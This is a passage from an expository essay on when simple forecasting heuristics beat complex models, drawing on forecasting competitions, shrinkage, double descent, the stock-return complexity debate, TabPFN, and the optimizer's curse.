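M6 tested decisions directly. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) describes the contest, which ran live for a year and covered 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, teams could update their portfolio and their forecast, which gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of every asset, and the benchmark forecast gave every fifth a probability of 20%.

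Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the benchmark forecast, 47 (28.8%) beat the benchmark portfolio, and 11 (6.7%) beat both. None of those 11 improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%. On the competition's error score, where lower is better, the benchmark got 0.160, the median team 0.162 and the average team 0.179. So a typical team forecast about as well as someone who knew nothing about the assets, and some teams did much worse.

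Good forecasters weren't better investors either, as the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was only 0.04. Some teams made returns of about 30%, but the organisers say one year is too short to separate skill from luck. Effort also varied, and 39 of the 163 teams submitted once and never updated.

M6 was a harder test of complex methods than M5 because when traders find a pattern in share prices, they trade on it until little of it remains. An M6 team therefore had to find something that well-funded professionals had missed. M5 teams forecast Walmart's sales, and customers don't change what they buy when a data scientist finds a pattern in it.

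### Flu and lapsed customers

Google Flu Trends predicted flu visits less accurately than a rule that repeated last week's official figure, but the Google model was not a strong one to test the rule against. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that it overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. Anyone who had compared its estimates with the official reports could have corrected much of this error. It was also trained on years in which flu peaked in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Searches are an imperfect measure of illness, because people search for flu when it is in the news, even when they are not ill.

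Search data can still be useful. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Castle, 2021) cites work by Jurgen Doornik in which searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped to predict flu visits. In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou combined searches with past official figures in a complex model called ARGO. It beat both Google's model, which had been badly maintained, and the simple last-week rule that had outperformed Google's model. Google closed Flu Trends the same year.

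The second well-known case comes from marketing. Shops and airlines often want to know which past customers are still active, for example so that they don't send catalogues to the rest. Managers often use a hiatus rule, which treats customers as active if they have bought something within a set period, such as the last nine months. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, a standard academic method. The model assumes that each customer buys at random, at their own average rate, until dropping out for good. It estimates how the buying and dropout rates vary between customers, then calculates the chance that each one is still active.

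Wübben and von Wangenheim fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and tested both methods on the next 40. Brighton and Gigerenzer give the share of customers that each classified correctly:

| Business | Hiatus rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 83% | 75% |
| Airline | 77% | 74% |
| Music | 77% | 77% |

The rule was more accurate than the model in two comparisons and tied in one. But these percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many customers came back. If only a quarter did, a manager who predicted that none would return would be right 75% of the time. The model was better at predicting all customers' combined purchases, which matters to firms. The rule's cut-off also came from experienced managers, who had seen far more than 40 weeks of sales.

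Pareto/NBD performed respectably but ignored how regularly customers buy. A customer who has bought every month for years and then stops for three months has probably left, while a three-month gap means little for someone who shops irregularly. Pareto/NBD treats these customers' gaps alike if they have bought equally often. As *Predicting Customer Lifetime Values* (2021) recounts, a later version called Pareto/GGG takes regularity into account. It predicted individual customers' future purchases better than both the original model and a simple heuristic. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017) suggests that standard models may also perform worse because they ignore direct marketing. In this field, simple rules did well against models with particular assumptions, and complex models improved when those assumptions did.

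### Deep learning since 2025

Those contests are old by the standards of machine learning, but a more recent one involves predicting gene activity. Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting these changes without doing the experiment.

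In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested five of these pretrained models and two other deep-learning models. One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. A simple baseline added together the measured effects of the two genes in each pair, on a logarithmic scale. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

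Another test had models predict the effects of switching genes on or off when the training data had no examples of those genes being switched. None of the deep-learning models, which were some of the best known in the field, consistently beat a linear model, or even a forecast that every new gene would have the average effect. The kind of data seemed to matter more than the amount. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells helped only a little, while a linear model improved when it used data from other experiments that altered genes.

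Henry Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the usual measures of error are misleading. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a forecast of the average effect can score well without containing any information specific to the gene in question. They found that deep-learning models did beat simple baselines such as the average on measures designed to separate informative forecasts from uninformative ones. This is a serious objection to the second test but a weaker one to the first, because adding two measured effects already gives an informative forecast, and a model that beats the average may not beat that sum.

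Time-series forecasting has moved further in favour of complex models. In 2023, Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed that simple linear models beat the leading transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, on nine standard data sets. Those transformers were trained from scratch on each data set. Developers have since trained models on huge collections of series from many fields, and these models can forecast a new series without further training.

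These pretrained models now beat the traditional simple methods on broad public benchmarks. On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that Amazon researchers released in 2025, Amazon's model Chronos-2 had roughly half the error of a forecast that repeats the last seasonal pattern. A combination of standard statistical methods had only about a fifth less error than that forecast. Amazon built both the model and the benchmark, but pretrained models also lead on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from Salesforce.

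A pretrained model may already have been trained on the test series, or on very similar ones. Both benchmarks label models whose training data overlap with the test data, which helps with the obvious cases. Averages over many tasks can also hide individual tasks where repeating the last value is still hard to beat. But someone choosing a general-purpose forecasting method today has much less reason to start with a simple rule than someone choosing in 2000, or even in 2023.

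### Which contests people hear about

Researchers often retell the best stories of simple rules beating famous models. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, for instance, credit a tally of factors that the historian Allan Lichtman uses to predict US presidential elections with being right every time since 1984. In 2024 Lichtman wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win. So many people predict elections that someone was likely to get ten in a row right, and that person's method was likely to become well known.

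Publication can also favor complex methods. Their inventors can publish their luckiest results, as probably happened with some of the portfolio rules said to beat equal shares. Green and Armstrong argue that journals reward complexity, and they describe an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees read the summaries of two papers. The readers rated a summary's quality higher when Eriksson had added a sentence with an irrelevant equation.

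Open competitions avoid some of this, because the organisers fix the data and the scoring before anyone knows who will win. The M5 organisers also sent a journal editor ten predictions about the outcome before the competition began. But the organisers still choose the data, and a contest on Walmart's sales can't show how often simple rules win in general.

Studies that run the same methods on many data sets come closer to answering that. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a test of the hiatus rule on 60 data sets about events that may recur, such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. Overall, the rule predicted better than logistic regression and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. *Prediction with Smart Data*, which also uses a library of 60 data sets, reports that the rule beats complex methods in many of them, and that giving those methods more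 variables does not help. It attributes this mainly to how informative the time since the last event is, and less to small samples. This explanation supports the rule but also limits how widely the result applies, since one would expect recent events to matter in most of these problems.

Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek (2017) tested simple and advanced regression methods on 60 real data sets. Simple methods such as equal weights often beat the advanced ones, especially when there were few cases to learn from. At least one simple method did well on nearly every data set, though no single one did well on all of them. A forecaster has to pick the rule before seeing the results, and picking well takes either data or knowledge of the problem, so this finding supports simple rules less strongly than it appears to.

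### When simple rules tend to win

Two of the conditions that recur in these contests, few observations and a weak signal, are closely linked. Suppose a forecaster has *n* past cases and *p* cues, and the best possible linear formula would explain a share *R*² of the variation in outcomes. The simple option is to predict the average every time, with an error equal to the whole variance, *V*. If the cues follow a normal distribution, a fitted regression has an expected squared error of about

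(1 − *R*²)*V* × (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1).

The first part is the noise that even the best formula leaves. The fraction is the extra cost of estimating *p* weights from *n* cases. The regression beats the average only if this is less than *V*, which simplifies to

*n* > 1 + *p*/*R*².

With 20 cues that explain half of the variation, a forecaster needs more than 41 cases for regression to beat predicting the average. If the same cues explain only 5%, the forecaster needs more than 401. Cues that explain ten times as much of the variation therefore cut the data needed to about a tenth. Most real contests use simple rules that are better than predicting the average and complex methods that are better than plain regression, so the threshold will differ, but the number of cases and the share of variation explained still matter.

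This helps explain why machine learning did so well in M5 after struggling before. In the original training data, a model fitted to one product in one store has at most 1,913 days of sales to learn from. A model trained on all 30,490 such series has up to 58 million observations and can use the same parameters for every series. As with the school averages, pooling helps only because the products have a lot in common.

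The strength of the signal mattered within M5 as well. On average, the 50 best teams' errors were 40% lower than the benchmark's for total sales, about 23% lower for departments, and about 3% lower for individual products. Total sales follow clear weekly and seasonal patterns, while a single product may sell twice one day and not at all the next. The signal was even weaker in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out.

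The remaining condition is a changing environment, and here Castle thinks that simplicity gets credit it doesn't deserve. What matters, on this view, is how quickly a method adapts. Take a series that varies randomly around a mean *μ*, with variance σ², until the mean suddenly jumps to *μ*\*. A forecaster who keeps predicting the old mean will have an expected squared error of

σ² + (*μ*\* − *μ*)²

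in every period after the jump. A forecaster who repeats the last value makes one large error and then recovers. But that forecaster also copies the random part of the last value, so the expected squared error is 2σ² even when nothing changes. Repeating the last value is therefore better after the jump if the jump is bigger than σ, and worse if it is smaller.

Both forecasts are extremely simple, but only repeating the last value copes with change. Even so, it always lags behind a trend. If flu cases double every week, it predicts half the true number each time, so Castle warns against using it in the early stages of an epidemic. A complex model can also adapt quickly if its designers build that in. Smyl's winning entry in M4 did so by smoothing each series separately, which kept its estimate of the current level up to date while the neural network learned from the rest.

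## When better prior knowledge removes the simple rule's advantage

Most of the complex methods that lost to simple rules had to learn everything from the task's data. Ordinary regression, for example, starts with no assumption about how large a cue's weight is likely to be. A simple rule fixes in advance much of what regression has to estimate, so it has an implicit prior. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) prove that Bayesian regression turns into tallying or take-the-best when its prior becomes infinitely strong. They also find that Bayesian regression with a moderately strong prior usually predicts better than either the heuristic or ordinary regression. If so, ignoring information is rarely the best policy, even where it beats ordinary regression.

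### Tallying and take-the-best as extreme priors

The construction starts from ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

squared error on the training cases + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

A penalty θ of zero gives ordinary regression, and a larger one pulls the weights towards zero. A Bayesian gets the same weights by assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η. The penalty then equals σ²/η², where σ² is the noise variance, so a narrower bell curve, which is a stronger prior, gives a larger penalty.

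To get tallying, Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known. A higher league position, for instance, may or may not help predict that a football team will win, but it shouldn't count against the team. This assumption cuts off half of each weight's bell curve. As η shrinks, the amount by which the data shift each weight falls in proportion to η², while the spread of the prior falls only in proportion to η. The data's effect therefore becomes negligible by comparison, and every weight approaches the mean of the same half bell curve, about 0.8η. The weights are tiny but equal, and only their ratios matter when choosing between two objects, so the result is tallying.

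Take-the-best needs a different model, which runs one regression for each cue. Each regression includes all the cues, but its prior shrinks the weights of every cue except its own. With no prior, every regression gives the same result as ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each regression uses only its own cue, with a weight of 2*v* − 1, where *v* is the cue's validity, so validities of 0.9 and 0.7 give weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The model follows the regression with the largest output. In that case, this is the regression for the most valid cue on which the objects differ, so the model makes the same choice as take-the-best.

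Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used to argue for heuristics. They trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs of objects and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The less-is-more effects appeared again in the model that learns cue directions from the data. With 10 or 20 training pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it on 18. But priors of intermediate strength were more accurate than the methods at either extreme.

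In the model with known cue directions, intermediate priors again did best on every data set and at every sample size. But regression now beat tallying, even with ten training pairs. Knowing the cue directions was enough to reverse the usual result, because regression could no longer get them wrong. A real forecaster might not know the directions, since Parpart and colleagues took them from the complete data sets.

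These tests may be flawed because splitting the data by pairs lets the same house or city appear in both training and test pairs, much like the overlap Brighton found in Chater's contest. Parpart and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on objects that had not appeared in training. The heuristics did slightly better, but the peaks stayed in about the same place.

They also found the best prior strength by looking at test results, which a forecaster can't do. This matters less than it might because the best strength for a given data set hardly changed with the amount of training data.

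### Why ignoring information is not optimal, and when that matters

These results have a theoretical explanation. Ignoring a cue is one way of using the data, so the best way can't be worse than ignoring it. Given a correct prior, Bayesian inference is the best way on average, so more information cannot lower its expected accuracy. A less-is-more effect can therefore arise only when at least one of the methods uses the information badly.

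Researchers on the heuristics side can accept this but deny that it helps much, since a correct prior belongs to Savage's small worlds. In *Referee report* (2019), Henry Brighton answered reviewers of another paper and defended simple rules on narrower grounds. He wrote that he was "not entirely convinced" by general claims for simple models, since a simple model can have high variance and a complex one low variance. A method should be judged by how well it predicts on the problem at hand.

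That is a good reply to the theorem but a weaker one to the tests, because nobody gave the intermediate models a correct prior. Parpart and colleagues even say that their take-the-best model misdescribes the problem by treating one outcome as several. The model still predicted better than the heuristic, on data that heuristics researchers had chosen.

If an intermediate prior predicts better than take-the-best, the only remaining reason to use the heuristic is that it takes less effort, which is the accuracy-effort trade-off. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people's brains can compute anything like the intermediate models. If they can't, people may use heuristics as an approximation that requires less computation.

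### Shrinking the school averages

The school example, with its variances of 100 within schools and 4 between them, shows how an intermediate prior works. Instead of choosing between a school's own mean and the national mean, the ministry can give the school's own mean a weight *w* and the national mean the rest. Write *v* for 100/*n*, the variance of a mean of *n* scores. The expected squared error is then

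*w*²*v* + (1 − *w*)² × 4.

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. The sum is smallest when *w* = 4/(4 + *v*), which gives an error of 4*v*/(4 + *v*). Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it shrinks each school's difference from the national mean.

| Scores per school | Separate means | Pooled mean | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | about 4 | 3.33 |
| 25 | 4 | about 4 | 2.00 |
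| 100 | 1 | about 4 | 0.80 |

With five scores, the weight on the school's own mean is 4/24, or one sixth. If the national mean is 50 and five pupils at one school average 62, the ministry should estimate that school's mean as 52. Shrinkage improves only slightly on pooling with five scores, but with 25 it has half the error of either pooling or separate means. The formula gives pooling if the schools have no real differences, and separate means if the differences could be of any size. These two methods are the ends of the same kind of scale that Parpart and colleagues built.

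The formula needs the true variance between schools, which the ministry might get wrong. If it assumes a variance of *a* instead of 4, the weight becomes *a*/(*a* + *v*) and the error changes:

| Assumed variance between schools | Error, 5 scores | Error, 25 scores | Error, 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.72 | 1.25 |
| 4 (correct) | 3.33 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 5.19 | 2.72 | 0.90 |

Assuming too much variation does harm when data are scarce, and assuming too little does harm when data are plentiful. With five scores, shrinkage with an assumed variance of 16 does worse than the national mean. With 100 scores, shrinkage with an assumed variance of 1 does worse than separate means. But the assumed variance doesn't have to be very accurate for shrinkage to beat both simple methods. With five scores, any value up to 10 is good enough, and with 100 scores, any value above 1.5 is.

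The ministry can also estimate the variance between schools. With five scores per school, the observed means should have a variance of 4 + 20 = 24. The ministry knows from the spread of scores within schools that 20 of this is noise, and subtracting it leaves 4. If scores follow a bell curve, this estimate would typically be off by about 0.6 with data from 3,000 schools, but by about 11 with data from ten, which would make it useless. The ministry thus gets its prior for each school from data on the other schools, and a ministry with few schools would have to get it elsewhere.

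Shrinkage lowers the average error, but not the error for every school. Take a selective school whose true average is 10 points above the national one. With five scores, shrinkage would typically estimate the school's average about 8 points too low. If the ministry knows that the school is selective, it should compare the school with other selective schools instead.

### More parameters and less variance

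Shrinkage also explains double descent, a pattern that Mikhail Belkin and colleagues documented in 2019 and that seems to contradict the usual account of bias and variance. On that account, a model with more parameters has more variance, so prediction error falls and then rises as models grow. In double descent, the error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, at which point the model can fit the training data exactly, but it falls again as the model grows further.

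This happens because beyond this point infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, so the fitting method determines which one is used. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty goes to zero.

Suppose a model is fitted to one observation with an outcome of 1. If the model has one feature and its value is 0.1, the weight has to be 10, and a new case with a feature value of 1 gets a forecast of 10. Now add a second feature, with a value of 1 in the training case. The smallest weights that fit exactly are about 0.1 and 0.99, so a new case with both features equal to 1 gets a forecast of about 1.1. The larger model fits the observation just as well and makes a much less extreme forecast.

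For a large number of observations *T*, uncorrelated features and noise variance σ², fitting *P* weights adds a variance of about

σ² × *P*/(*T* − *P*) when *P* is below *T*, and σ² × *T*/(*P* − *T*) when it is above.

With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, this gives the following figures:

| Parameters | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added variance | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

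So the number of parameters alone does not determine variance, and a model with 1,000 parameters can have the same variance as one with 10. In some models, bias also contributes to the peak. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) proves that bias, like variance, becomes infinite there when the features are random transformations of the inputs.

The large model can still predict poorly despite its low variance. In this simplified setting, its small weights capture only about *T*/*P* of the true signal, so the 1,000-parameter model misses nine tenths of it. As the model grows, its forecasts approach a constant. Very large models predict well when the signal lies mainly in the few directions along which the data vary most, because a preference for small weights then happens to be a good prior.

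Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, therefore recommend measuring a model's complexity by its effective degrees of freedom, roughly how strongly its fitted values respond to the training data. By that measure, a regression on 1,000 features with a very large penalty has about one degree of freedom, and an ordinary regression on 15 features has 16.

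### Do stock returns show a virtue of complexity?

The main debate over these ideas is about stock returns. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) claims to prove that simple models "severely understate" how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In its most striking example, a model forecasts next month's return on the US stock market from only 12 months of data. The model combines 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio and inflation, in 6,000 random ways and takes the sine and cosine of each combination, which gives 12,000 features. An investor who bet in proportion to the forecasts would have done well, and better as the number of features grew.

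This would overturn the conclusion from equal shares, where even ten years of data were not enough to estimate expected returns well. But Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that the model learns almost nothing from the 12 months. Because the model has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, with the most weight on months whose 15 variables were most like today's. Since most of these variables change slowly, those are usually the latest months. The result is a momentum strategy, which profits if recent returns continue. It also takes smaller positions when the variables are volatile, because past months are then less like the present.

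Nagel built a simple rule to do the same. It gives the past 12 returns linearly declining weights and bets less when the variables are volatile. Its information ratio, the return not explained by the market divided by the volatility of that return, was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the 12,000-feature model. Accounting for the rule also removed about two thirds of the model's return that the market did not explain.

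Nagel then altered the past returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The model still took positions that would profit if recent returns continued, and its information ratio dropped to −0.193. The loss was only marginally significant, but a model that had learned about momentum from the data should have changed its positions. In another test, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the 15 variables, which destroyed much of the information in them. The model did nearly as well as before, with a ratio of 0.228.

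Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding a constant to the regression, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. The model's forecasts then closely follow the average return of the past 12 months. These are the Sharpe ratios for bets based on each forecast and for simply holding the market:

| Period | 12,000 features | Past 12-month average | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
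| 1975–2020 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

When Guo and colleagues used recent data to set the penalty, the penalty took its largest allowed value in 47.68% of months, which reduced the model to the historical average. They also gave the model features from randomly chosen other periods. About two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original model.

Kelly and Malamud, who invented the model, reject the criticism. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they say that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. One dispute is over the missing constant. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean lecture slides, they say they left it out to stop the model from simply learning momentum. Guo and colleagues respond that the model without a constant picks up the historical average anyway, because its features don't average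 zero, and that its forecasting power disappears when the features do average zero.

Another dispute concerns how to compare models of different sizes. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of more features disappears if one averages the forecasts from many random sets of features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. This is a fair point, but it makes "complexity" less precise than the number of parameters in one model.

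Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test with artificial variables that changed as slowly as the real ones, and the strategy failed on them. Nagel replies that the artificial variables had constant volatility, so the test removed the part of the strategy that adjusts to volatility. His own sign-flipping test keeps that part, which makes it the better test of whether the model learned anything from the variables.

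So the 12-month result is poor evidence that a complex model can learn from very little data. The model had a strong built-in prior favouring momentum. Nobody chose this prior deliberately, and it happened to suit the market before the 1970s. This doesn't refute the general theory, and Nagel expects large models with suitable shrinkage to beat artificially small ones given enough data.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, makes the shrinkage condition more precise by proving that such models can't beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is below a minimum, however strong the signal. The signal also has to be stronger if the relationship between variables and returns drifts over time. With a suitable penalty, Laguerre's random-feature portfolios did better than one built on short-term reversals, so the method can be useful in finance. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized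 models with posterior drift*, found that returns from this kind of market timing varied greatly from one 15-year period to another, and they advise caution.

### Pretraining as a source of priors

Unlike the ministry, which could estimate a prior from thousands of schools, a researcher with 200 patients and no good theory doesn't have thousands of similar data sets to estimate one from. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data that Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides a prior learned from simulated data sets.

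Most of the computation happens before the network receives a real table. A program generates a random system of variables, each calculated from some of the others plus noise, and uses it to produce a table. The network receives some rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of other rows. Its developers repeat this with a vast number of generated tables and adjust the network to reduce its errors.

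*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this amounts to Bayesian inference. Many invented systems could have produced the rows given to the network. The prediction with the lowest expected error averages over all of these systems and gives more weight to those that fit the rows better. Training pushes the network towards that average, so the collection of invented systems acts as its prior.

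The school example is a small case of the same thing. Suppose the ministry simulated many countries using its two variances and trained a network to predict each school's true average from five scores and the national mean. Without being given the formula, the network would learn to predict a value about a sixth of the way from the national mean to the average of the school's five scores.

At prediction time, the researcher gives TabPFN the 200 patients with known outcomes along with the new ones. The network predicts the new patients' outcomes without changing its weights. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies the two latest versions of TabPFN to the properties of explosives and similar materials. It reports that TabPFN took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program.

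The method is also no longer limited to very small tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives row limits of 1,000 for the original TabPFN, 10,000 for the 2025 version and a million for TabPFN-3, released in 2026. Another variant is also trained on real tables. Competitors include a model from Google.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports mixed results for TabPFN-3 against XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 to XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes data set and 0.901 to 0.885 on a heart disease data set, but these leads are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. XGBoost was clearly ahead on data from two large intensive-care databases, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. A general prior should help less as real data accumulate, which may explain the difference, although the data sets also differ in other ways.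 TabPFN's narrow leads over XGBoost also do not show that it would beat take-the-best on 83 German cities.

TabPFN shows that computation done in advance can partly replace data that a task lacks. This works only because the invented tables resemble real ones, and people had to work out how to invent them. Simulating more tables from a badly chosen set of systems would bring the network closer to the wrong prior. The ministry would have the same problem if it simulated countries with a variance of 16 between schools.

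### Choosing the rule

A good prior can be a well-chosen heuristic, but no single heuristic did well on all of Lichtenberg and Şimşek's data sets, so someone has to choose which to use. That choice is itself an inference, and it can require more data than using the heuristic does.

In the 1999 tests, take-the-best was right 71% of the time on average and tallying 69%. Suppose two rules with these accuracies disagree on a fifth of cases. In 11% of all cases, only the better rule is right, and in 9%, only the other is. It would take about 2,000 independent cases for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, and someone with that many cases could probably fit a good complex model. But choosing the worse rule lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. If the gap were ten points and the rules disagreed equally often, about 76 cases would be enough. The mistakes that reduce accuracy most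 are therefore the easiest to detect, provided the environment stays the same.

When conditions change, a rule's past record may no longer apply. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in US industry returns. A complex model needs a long history to keep its variance down, but a long history includes more outdated data. A simple model trained on recent months can therefore predict better after a sudden change. Capponi and colleagues argue that forecasters should choose the model and the length of history together. Their procedure compares candidates in pairs, decides how far back to look for each pair, and eliminates the losers.

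From 1990 to 2016, the procedure explained 4.9% of the variation in returns relative to a forecast of zero, which was 14% better than the best method with a fixed history. It helped most in recessions. In the 1990 recession, it explained 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed history, while medium and long histories did worse than forecasting zero. So a simple model may be the right choice in a recession, but it can take an elaborate calculation to find that out.

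Such a procedure can choose only among the candidates that someone gives it. Likewise, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy points out in *Referee report* that the simple and complex models in Brighton's example of tracing burglars both assume that burglars tend to work within some distance of home, and that this assumption came from a theory about burglars. Brighton agreed that knowledge of causes should guide a model when people have it. But he replied that for many problems people know next to nothing about the causes, and that the hard part is choosing the right features.

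## Why searching harder or planning further can worsen a choice

In the cases so far, most of the computation went into fitting models to data. Computation can also go into comparing options, such as more programmes to fund, more moves ahead in a game, or more possible answers to a question. A more thorough search finds more good options, but it also finds more that look good only because of a mistake in the estimate, and searching further doesn't show which are which.

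### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a charity estimates the value of several programmes and funds the one with the highest estimate. The programmes' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 4, so the estimates have a variance of 5.

Write *e*(*N*) for the average size of the largest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The winning estimate then averages √5 × *e*(*N*). Only a fifth of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences, so on average only a fifth of the winning estimate is real:

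true value of the winner = √5 × *e*(*N*) / 5.

| Programmes considered | Winner's estimated value | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The charity finds a better programme each time it considers ten times as many, but each gain is smaller than the last. Its disappointment also grows, from 2.75 with ten programmes to 4.49 with a hundred.

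James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Even when each estimate is unbiased, picking the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias. In their example, someone chooses between three options using estimates with a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced a figure of 0.22 caused by a simulation error. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options.

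The remedy is the same shrinkage that helped with the school averages. If the charity divides every estimate by five, the highest of the ten estimates becomes 0.69, which is right on average. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the problem, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. This method can use the options themselves to estimate how much to shrink.

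Shrinkage doesn't change which programme the charity picks here, because all the estimates are equally noisy and keep their order. It matters much more when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the charity knows the exact values of ten programmes, the best of which is worth 1.54 on average. It then makes quick estimates of 90 more, with an error variance of 24. The highest of all 100 estimates will nearly always be one of the quick ones. On average, that programme will seem to be worth about 12 but actually be worth about 0.49. The longer list therefore lowers the value of the charity's choice by about two thirds, even if the quick estimates cost nothing. A charity that shrank each quick estimate to a twenty-fifth of its size would usually stick with one of the original ten.

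### Rare but huge mistakes

With bell-curve errors of equal size, a wider search always helps a little. That can change if the errors have heavier tails, which means that very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. For example, suppose that one estimate in 200 is far too high because somebody put the decimal point in the wrong place. Whenever the list includes such a mistake, that programme wins, and its true value is only average. The chance that *N* programmes include no such mistake is 0.995 to the power of *N*, so the winner's expected true value is

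0.995^*N* × *e*(*N*)/√5.

| Programmes considered | True value without the mistakes | True value with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.01 |

The charity does best with about 40 programmes, and with 1,000 it might as well choose at random. This is a less-is-more effect.

More realistic errors can have the same effect. If true values follow a bell curve and errors have much heavier tails, an extremely high estimate is almost certainly an error, so the true value of the chosen option falls back towards the average as the list grows. If the true values have heavy tails, as with the profits of start-up companies, an extremely high estimate is more likely to be real, and a wide search can find a very good option. A charity that knows about the decimal-point errors can also recheck any estimate that looks too good, and then a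 longer list helps it again.

### Planning too far ahead

A planner also has to predict what each action will lead to, and mistakes in those predictions affect every later step. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between states and each action brings a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. The weight given to a reward is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about ten steps when γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when γ is 0.99.

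The problem itself fixes how much later rewards really matter, which is γₑ. But the agent can use a smaller γ when it works out its policy, meaning which action to take in each state. With a perfect model of the world, a shorter horizon can save computation but can't improve the policy. Jiang and colleagues asked what happens when the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the probabilities from *n* observations of each action in each state. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

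*R*(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2*R*/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2*SAP*/δ) / 2*n*].

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions, and *P* the number of policies that would be best under some set of probabilities.

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. The two terms play roughly the same roles as bias and variance. The second term grows partly because *P*, the number of candidate policies, increases with the horizon. An agent that cares only about the next reward has one candidate policy, barring ties. With ten states, two actions and a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be the best. An agent with a poor model then has many more policies that may look good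 by mistake, as the charity did with its longer list.

The bound shows why a medium horizon can be best, but it is too loose to show which horizon is best. If γₑ is 0.99 and the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.9, the first term alone allows a loss of 90*R*, and no policy can earn more than 100*R* in total.

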